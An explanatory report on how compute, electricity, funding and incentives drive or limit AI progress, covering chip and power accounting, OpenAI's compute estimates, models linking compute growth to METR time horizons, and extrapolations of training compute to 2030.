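# How compute, funding, infrastructure and incentives drive or block AI and automation, and how they are forecast

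## The inputs to AI progress and how they are measured

Developing artificial intelligence (AI) requires specialised chips, buildings to house them, electricity to run them and money to pay for it all. Companies combine these inputs with researchers, methods and data to produce AI models, which are programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Forecasting AI therefore involves counting chips, power connections and dollars as well as studying what the models can do.

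Researchers in this field usually call computing power "compute". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with input from more than 100 experts, lists compute as one of three drivers of progress in the most capable systems, along with better algorithms and data. Forecasters give compute the most attention, probably because it is the easiest of the three to measure. Unlike an idea for a better algorithm, a chip has a price, a power rating and a delivery date.

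### From money to capability and back

The chain of inputs begins with money, which an AI company, or more often a cloud provider it rents from, spends on chips and a data centre with an electricity supply. Once the chips are running, the company has compute to divide among three uses. Some goes to experiments, which include testing new ideas and generating artificial training data. Some goes to the final training run, the long calculation that produces a finished model. The rest goes to inference, which means running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Customers' payments for inference help to buy the next round of chips.

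In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), chief financial officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes this loop. She notes that the company's compute and revenue both grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, and she believes that more compute would have brought in customers even faster. She may be right, but we can't tell from this parallel growth which caused the other, and a finance chief has an obvious reason to argue that spending on compute pays off.

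OpenAI's revenue in 2024 did not cover its spending on compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles much of the public data on AI's inputs, estimates that OpenAI earned around $3.7 billion that year and spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), plus nearly $2 billion on inference. The spending figures are approximate because they come from investor documents that still contained projections for the last quarter, but the gap is far too wide to be due to rounding. Investors covered it because they expected much larger revenue later. Investors' expectations are therefore also an input to AI progress, and they can rise or collapse well before revenue does.

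How a company divides its compute matters as much as how much it has. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), whereas R&D had taken the larger share a year earlier. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10% of this spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed what they spent. The sample is only three companies, and the estimates have wide error bars. Shares of spending may also differ from shares of calculations performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

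Training compute, the amount used to train one model, can fall while a company's total R&D compute rises. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's annual spending on R&D compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Someone who looked only at the final training runs would have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

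### Drivers and blockers, progress and automation

Here, a driver is an input or incentive that speeds up this chain when it increases, and a blocker is one that slows the chain when it is scarce or withdrawn. The same factor can be either, depending on the time and place. Power is a driver where a site has cheap electricity and a ready connection, because a developer can switch chips on early and run them at low cost. If the grid operator cannot connect the site for several years, power is a blocker, and chips the developer has already paid for sit in storage. Funding can also change from a driver to a blocker. Bengio and colleagues note that if investments on the present scale fail to generate revenue, companies may cut them sharply, which would slow the growth in training compute.

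Whether a factor matters also depends on the other inputs. More electricity does nothing for a company that cannot get chips to use it.

A second distinction is between AI progress, which is change in what systems can do, and automation, which is change in the work people and firms use them to do. Bengio and colleagues give examples of how long automation can lag behind capability: software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five further years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Slow regulatory approval blocks automation without changing capability. A company that spends another billion dollars on experiments with a model it never releases advances capability without increasing automation, at least for a time.

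Compute can affect how widely the most capable AI models are used without changing how capable they are. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of compute for inference would raise the price of these models and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. Conversely, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that when useful AI gets cheaper, more tasks become worth giving to it.

AI progress and automation are still connected through revenue, since customers pay for work done. Anything that holds back automation for long enough will reduce the money available for progress, unless investors keep paying in the hope of later use. Friar named closing the gap between what AI makes possible and how people use it as OpenAI's priority for 2026, which suggests that the company also sees the gap as a commercial problem.

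### Four units

The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed, so multiplying it by the chip's running time gives the number of operations.

AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of simply counting them. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. (Each number in an 8-bit operation is stored in eight bits; shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process.) Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

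These are peak speeds from a specification sheet, and real chips fall short of them, often because they are waiting for data from memory or other chips. The choice of measure can change the apparent trend. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, but 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations.

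Electrical power, in gigawatts (GW), is the measure that companies disclose most readily, but a figure is hard to use unless it is clear what it covers. The narrowest measure counts only the rated power of the chips. IT power adds the servers and networking around them, and facility power also adds cooling and losses. A whole data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

Dollar figures are a worse measure because they can refer to the cost of making a chip, the price a customer pays for it or the full cost of a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the chips from four large designers in 2025 cost roughly $53 billion, excluding networking, cooling, buildings and land. Capital expenditure (capex), the usual headline number, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, and for AI it is now approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI mostly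 rents its compute from cloud companies whose capex already includes the equipment, so adding its rent to their capex would count the same chips twice.

Denain and Wu give the formula that connects operations to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The chip-hours a training run needs equal its total FLOP divided by the product of the chips' peak FLOP/s, their utilisation and 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 25% utilisation, on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, the standard for training in Denain and Wu's sample, needs about 112 million chip-hours. That is 47 days on 100,000 chips, and at $2 per chip-hour it costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu allow utilisation between 15% and 35% for this kind of training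 and prices between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour, so the same run could cost between $120 million and $560 million.

### A worked case: OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 GW of compute at the end of 2025, enough power for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from that figure. The ranges below are 90% intervals, meaning Epoch AI thinks each has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

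| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding error in the disclosure | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Correction in case the figure means facility power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Delay between Nvidia's sale and first use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
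| Power overhead beyond the server | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| Compute | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The table includes the installation delay because it determines which chips OpenAI had. OpenAI uses mainly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling, shifted by the time it takes to install them. The mix affects how much computing capacity the same power can support. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power, so 1,950 MW would run 1.34 million of them. A newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e, so the same power would yield about 2.36 million H100e. The estimate of 1.74 million H100e is between these figures because OpenAI had both kinds of chip.

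Epoch AI checked this estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at plausible hourly prices implies 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. The agreement for 2025 is reassuring, but the methods are not fully independent. If OpenAI meant facility power rather than IT power, the total could be as low as about 1 million H100e, and Epoch AI prefers the IT reading partly because it agrees better with the spending estimate (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

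### Stocks, flows and rates of growth

The 1.74 million H100e is a stock, an amount that exists on a given date. Chip sales per quarter and capex per year are flows, amounts per unit of time that add to a stock. The size of the world's stock of AI compute depends on whether one counts chips sold or chips running. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but if chips take one or two quarters to be installed, only about 12 to 16 million would have been running.

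The stock of chips can grow at a different rate from the flow of new purchases. If an industry has 20 million chips and buys 10 million more every year, its purchases do not grow, but its stock grows by half in the first year and by a third in the second. With flat spending, total compute can therefore keep growing for a long time, but at a slower rate each year.

Analysts often compare flows by scaling a short period up to a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid just under $10 billion for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* scales this up to almost $40 billion a year. Revenue scaled up this way is called a run rate, and in a fast-growing company it is well above the revenue recorded for the year. Friar gives OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2024 as $6 billion, which is compatible with the $3.7 billion mentioned above, the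 company's revenue over the whole year.

Forecasters express growth either as a factor per year or as a doubling time, and the conversion between them is:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly factor)

Compute that grows by a factor of 2 a year doubles every 12 months. A factor of 2.5 means doubling every 9 months, 3 every seven and a half, and 4 every 6. Growth of 70% a year is a factor of 1.7, which means doubling in almost 16 months. The growth rate also depends on the unit. OpenAI's compute tripled in 2025 when measured in gigawatts but roughly quadrupled in H100 equivalents (H100e), because newer chips do more computation per watt.

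### How forecasters estimate future supply

Six methods recur in the forecasts, often in combination:

- Trend extrapolation: fit a growth rate to past data and continue it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does for the chips, cost and power of the largest machines.
- Supply models: start from factory output and work out how many finished chips it allows.
- Project tracking: follow individual data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, then estimate their power, compute and cost.
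- Financial arithmetic: compare planned spending with revenue, cash flow and borrowing to see whether the companies can pay.
- Economic models: write the loop from investment to capability and back as equations, so that a change in one part alters the others.
- Expert judgement: ask specialists or practised forecasters for probabilities, through surveys or through markets where people bet on the outcome.

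## How much AI progress slows when compute growth slows

Forecasts of chips, electricity and money show how much compute AI developers are likely to have. Predicting what AI systems will be able to do also requires an estimate of how compute translates into capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that if the growth rate of R&D compute halves, the length of task that AI systems can complete will also grow at half the rate. Their result depends on several strong assumptions, and evidence from 2026 has cast doubt on one of them, that compute rather than research labour determines how fast methods improve.

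### Task length as a measure of progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to complete most of them as fast as they can. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that shows how the agent's chance of success changes with task length, measured as the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because agents are more reliable on shorter tasks.

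A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people who timed them had never seen the projects before, so an agent with a two-hour horizon couldn't replace an experienced employee for two hours. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in that time. Agents also do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

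Forecasters like the measure because its trend has been regular. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up from 2024.

### From compute to time horizon

OpenAI's R&D compute grew at a roughly constant rate over the same period. Whitfill and colleagues reconstruct it from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates, and on a logarithmic chart it rises at almost the same slope as the time horizon. Two quantities that both grow steadily may have nothing to do with each other, so the causal claim has to come from a model. It starts with this equation:

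Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon and C is training compute in FLOP. A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods. If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice the compute. The product of A and C is called effective compute, and F is some smooth function that turns it into a time horizon. The equation assumes that better methods and more compute are interchangeable.

Let g be the growth rate of a quantity (strictly, the rate of change of its logarithm). Differentiating the equation gives:

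g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. For the growth of A, Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which methods improve, and E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ measures how strongly that speed responds to more experiments, while β measures how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve. Whitfill and colleagues leave research labour out of the equation because they assume that progress is limited by compute to test ideas, rather than by people or AI systems to think of them.

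Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If a company never increased its experiments, A would keep rising, this ratio would shrink and progress would fade. If experiments grow steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate that keeps the ratio constant:

g_A = (λ ÷ β) × g_E

At recent growth rates, half of this adjustment takes only months, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore the delay. They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, which means both grow at the same rate as the total, g_R. Substituting into the equation for the horizon gives their main result:

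g_Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g_R

Because g_Y and g_R were both constant in the historical data, γ must have been constant too. F must therefore be a power law, meaning that each extra 1% of effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, however long it already is. If F keeps this shape, the horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute.

### How companies divide their R&D compute

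The assumption that training and experiments keep constant shares of compute matters a lot, because final training runs took under 30% of R&D compute spending at the companies Denain and Wu studied. The appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper shows that changing shares cause no error if training and experiments use about equal amounts of compute. At OpenAI's split of roughly 10% for training and 90% for experiments, the result depends on the two growing at the same rate.

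Training compute and experiment compute don't always grow at the same rate, as OpenAI's smaller training run for GPT-5 showed. Suppose that final training runs take 10% of R&D compute, and that in one year experiment compute quadruples while training compute only doubles. With Whitfill and colleagues' parameters, the time horizon would then grow about a fifth more slowly than the main equation predicts.

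C and E are also hard to separate, because some synthetic data counted as experimental work goes straight into the finished model. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the leaders can copy methods that work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, so it is unclear whether a ratio estimated from OpenAI would apply to a follower.

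*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) identifies the split of R&D spending between staff, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns that AI companies could resolve. Better data may be coming, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

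### A test on two families of models

If F is a power law, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. For the rest, they inferred horizons from other benchmarks, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

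They fitted one slope to 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. However, the points flattened for the largest models, which had shorter horizons than the line implied.

Part of the flattening may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, whereas a developer trying to get the most from its compute would train larger models on more data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. The R² rose to 0.949, but some flattening remained.

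This is modest support, because the thirty points come from only two families and the same models appear on more than one benchmark. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive and note that other theories would also predict a straight line. The test gives a γ of about 0.45, so doubling training compute with unchanged methods would lengthen the horizon by about 37%.

### How fast methods improve

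Given a value for γ, the equation for horizon growth can be solved for g_A, the rate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 3.5-fold a year, meaning that the training compute needed to reach a given time horizon falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so wide that the central estimate means little by itself.

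Other methods give figures in the lower part of that range. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match the training loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They add that a fuller measure would include what models can do after training and account for methods whose benefit depends on scale.

Epoch AI thinks relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better data, or from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, slower compute growth would slow AI progress even more, because companies' existing methods would also yield smaller gains than the past trend implies.

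### What happens if compute growth halves

Suppose R&D compute has been growing fourfold a year and the time horizon has been doubling every seven months. If the growth rate halves, so that compute only doubles each year, the proportional rule implies that the horizon doubles every 14 months. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and uses a working month of 167 hours. Its last row is based on the assumption that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, or 3.2 hours.

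| Milestone | Doublings needed | Months at the old rate | Months at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week, 50% reliability | 1.3 | 9 | 19 |
| One working month, 50% reliability | 3.4 | 24 | 47 |
| One working year, 50% reliability | 7.0 | 49 | 98 |
| One working month, 80% reliability | 5.7 | 40 | 80 |

Each doubling takes seven months longer than before, so milestones that need more doublings are delayed more. Longer tasks need more doublings, and so does higher reliability, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter.

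Including research staff in the model makes the slowdown slightly milder. In one version, Whitfill and colleagues assume that both experiments and human labour improve methods, and that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the horizon in this example doubles about every 13 months.

### OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues apply the rule to a projection by OpenAI of its compute spending through 2030 that the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. They convert dollars into FLOP by assuming that price-performance (the computing speed a dollar buys) keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under this projection, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assume the 2029–2030 growth rate continues indefinitely after 2030.

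A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer partly because more of the progress toward that milestone has to happen from 2028 onward, when compute is growing more slowly.

If returns to compute diminish as they do in the Llama and Qwen results, Whitfill and colleagues' main projection understates the delays. When they fit a curve that allows for this flattening, the one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

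The projection is meant mainly as an illustration, and it rests on one company's plans in 2025. The slowdown it assumes has not yet begun. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A company that already uses a tenth or more of the world's AI compute can't keep growing that fast indefinitely, and limits on power, chips or money may slow it sooner.

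### Faster progress in 2026

Since 2024, time horizons have grown faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. In early 2026, METR released a new version of its test with more long tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in less than four months.

A constant ratio can't easily explain this. In Whitfill and colleagues' data for OpenAI, horizon and R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate, so a tenfold rise in the horizon would require almost ten times the R&D compute. OpenAI's total compute only quadrupled in 2025, and the share going to R&D fell. The comparison is rough because METR's trend also covers other companies' models, but the gap is large.

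*METR Time Horizons* attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Companies used little compute for this at first, so they could increase it very quickly. The commentary forecasts that this source of growth will run out once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of their spending, and that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. On this view, the old ratio was sound and the past two years are a temporary departure from it.

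METR's data can't settle the matter, because its tasks have become too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates in March, and does not test every leading model.

If the faster trend is real, a given slowdown in compute growth would cause a shorter delay. With a doubling every 3.6 months, halving compute growth would delay the one-month horizon in the table by one year instead of two.

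METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on time horizons, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

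Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check that share properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The period from 2023 to 2025 may also be a poor baseline, because METR allows that progress then may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

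If AI assistance does account for most of the acceleration, an equation for algorithmic progress that contains only experimental compute is missing something important.

### Could AI researchers make up for missing chips?

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. This is the main objection to using the model for forecasts. A company short of compute could assign more and better AI researchers to each experiment, to choose ideas more carefully and catch errors before an expensive run begins.

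In the version of the model that includes labour, faster growth in research labour can offset slower growth in compute. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, as in the earlier example, research labour, including AI's contribution, would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep the horizon on its old trend. That is a large increase, but perhaps not impossible if AI systems can do most of the work.

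This calculation assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Labour can easily replace compute if the elasticity is well above 1, but if it is near 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions and extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute.

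In Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes. When they allow for experiments that must grow along with the largest training runs, the estimate falls to about 0. So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Epoch AI suspects that important innovations help mainly at large scale, which, if correct, would favour the more pessimistic estimate. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on compute and wages, and they propose controlled experiments as a better test.

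AI systems that do research also need chips to run. If a company's stock of compute is fixed, it can't use the chips running these systems to test their ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour supplied by compute could replace human labour, but it deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. We therefore can't use its conditions for runaway progress to determine whether a chip shortage would prevent it.

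Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase in productivity, based on reported boosts to engineers' work, is about 9%. That increase has been getting larger, but both numbers are very uncertain.

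Making engineers more productive doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. In 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research labour and research also needs compute for experiments. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is much higher, but the overall effect should still be smaller than the effect on engineering for the same reason.

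Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this reasoning to challenge METR's figure of 80%. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling labour would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the labour. He argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute to test their additional ideas. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

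His argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can expand its experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. His way of dividing credit between AI and compute is also more useful for forecasting a compute slowdown. AI may have made the extra experiments worth paying for, but Anthropic could not have run them without the chips.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would significantly slow Anthropic over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this judgement, which changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year at the time, so its recent progress is weak evidence of how a company would fare if it could no longer get more chips.

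## Extrapolating the growth of computing power

The training compute of the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The simplest forecast is that this growth will continue. Such forecasts have worked well over short periods, but this one becomes doubtful over five years because several factors behind the growth have limits. The leading AI laboratories have used a rising share of the world's AI chips, and at recent growth rates they would use most of them within a few years.

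### Fitting a trend

To measure the trend, researchers plot each large model's training compute against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. They then fit this equation:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

C is training compute in FLOP, t is the date in years, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the data. The yearly growth factor is 10^b, so a slope b of 0.65 means compute grows about 4.5-fold a year.

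Estimates of compute growth depend on which models and years researchers include. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts growth at 4.1-fold a year for notable AI models since 2010. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from four to six. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and fivefold growth multiplies it by about 3,100.

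*AI in 2030*, a September 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, points out that extending the trend as it stood in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well. But a fitted line can't show when the growth will slow; for that, we need to know what has been driving it.

### Which factors can keep growing

Training compute is a product of four factors:

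training compute = hardware spending × price-performance × utilisation × run length

Hardware spending is the cost of the chips and servers in the cluster of connected machines that trains the model. Price-performance is peak FLOP/s per dollar. Since the factors multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply too.

In Epoch AI's data, the cost of leading clusters rose 1.9-fold a year and price-performance 1.3-fold. The power used by leading training runs grew 2.1-fold a year and their energy use about threefold, so each year's runs must have lasted about 1.4 times as long as the previous year's. Multiplying the growth in cost, price-performance and run length gives about 3.5-fold a year, somewhat less than the measured total. The estimates come from different sets of models and machines, so they needn't match exactly. Chips may also have gained speed by calculating with shorter, less precise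 numbers.

Of these factors, run length will probably stop growing first. If a company lets a training run last too long, a rival can start later with better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. Leading runs have reportedly settled at around two months. If runs get no longer while spending and price-performance keep growing at their past rates, training compute would grow only 2.5-fold a year, or about 90-fold in five years instead of 1,000-fold.

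*AI in 2030* expects run length to level off but still predicts four- to fivefold growth in training compute, so clusters would have to grow faster than they did in the past. They have done so recently. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Companies can also spread one run over several data centres, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

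Utilisation offers only a one-off gain. With Denain and Wu's range of 15% to 35%, even perfect use of the chips would raise compute three- to sevenfold, and real systems won't come close to that. Price-performance can improve more. One theoretical analysis suggests that chips can improve at least another 50-fold, which would take 15 years at 1.3-fold a year. Hardware spending has no technical limit, but it depends on buyers who are willing and able to pay.

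We can also write training compute in terms of the world's chips:

training compute = world stock of compute × share used by the run × utilisation × run length

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute, and it expected this stock to grow 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year while run length and utilisation stay the same, a leading run's share nearly doubles every year and reaches about 70% after five years, which is hard to believe. If the stock triples each year instead, the share reaches only 19%. Whether training compute can stay on trend until 2030 therefore depends heavily on how fast the world's stock of AI chips grows.

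### Three growth rates

Forecasts often mix up three quantities that have grown at different rates:

| Quantity | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 | 5 to 6 months |
| World stock of AI chips, in H100e | about 3 times in 2025 | 7 to 8 months |
| All compute used by OpenAI, in H100e | about 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025 | 6 months |

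The growth rate of training compute has the longest history but the weakest recent evidence. Developers that keep their trained models private rarely disclose how much compute they used, and Josh You of Epoch AI notes that data on these models is limited after early 2025. An Epoch AI summary with chip ownership data up to the end of 2025 still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run in late 2026 would be about eight times that size. Outsiders can't tell whether any company has trained a model with that much compute.

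Evidence is better for the world's stock of chips than for the labs' computing power, because chip designers report their sales. Epoch AI began publishing estimates for the labs in September 2026. Of the five labs, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its total capacity over time. The table gives the central estimates in H100 equivalents (H100e) and the growth calculated from them. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, now part of SpaceX.

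| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1× |
| All five | 1,464,000 | 6,141,000 | 4.2× |

Some of these figures are little better than guesses. The 2025 estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Epoch AI also had to assume what share of Google's chips Google DeepMind used in 2024, and called its range of 25% to 75% "a fairly unprincipled guess". Still, the labs as a group almost certainly grew faster than the world's stock, since four of the five central estimates show growth of nearly fourfold or more.

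### The case for continuing to 2030

*AI in 2030* predicts that the largest models of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025. The hardware for such a run would cost around $200 billion. Epoch AI assumes that the trend will continue unless there is a clear reason for it to stop, and examines what might stop it.

AI companies may not earn enough to justify the spending on computing power. Their revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. So far, revenue has beaten that trend. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up 3.5-fold since the start of the year.

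Training data could also run short. Text datasets grew 2.7-fold a year, and developers could use up the stock of public human-written text before 2027. Epoch AI expects images, video and synthetic data to fill the gap. To train its R1 model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly started with tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of human-written problems and solutions and had its models generate trillions of tokens of practice material from them. This kind of training uses a lot of compute but little human data.

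Epoch AI disputes the worry that serving users will leave too few chips for training, because a better-trained model needs less compute to do the same work. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for inference and 1 for training. If ten times as much training lets it achieve the same results with a tenth of the inference, it can use 10 units for each and cut the total from 101 to 20. Companies therefore have a reason to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. OpenAI's even split between R&D and inference in 2025 fits this reasoning, although final training runs were a small part of the R&D half.

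Epoch AI considers three kinds of change most likely to break the trend:

- Investors lose confidence, or governments regulate AI tightly.
- Chips or electricity run short.
- The way companies develop AI changes, for example because AI systems take over much of the research. This could speed up progress.

If new models stopped improving much, investors might lose confidence, and companies would then spend less on training and more on serving existing models cheaply. A new method alone probably wouldn't disrupt the growth of compute, since even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, didn't disrupt it.

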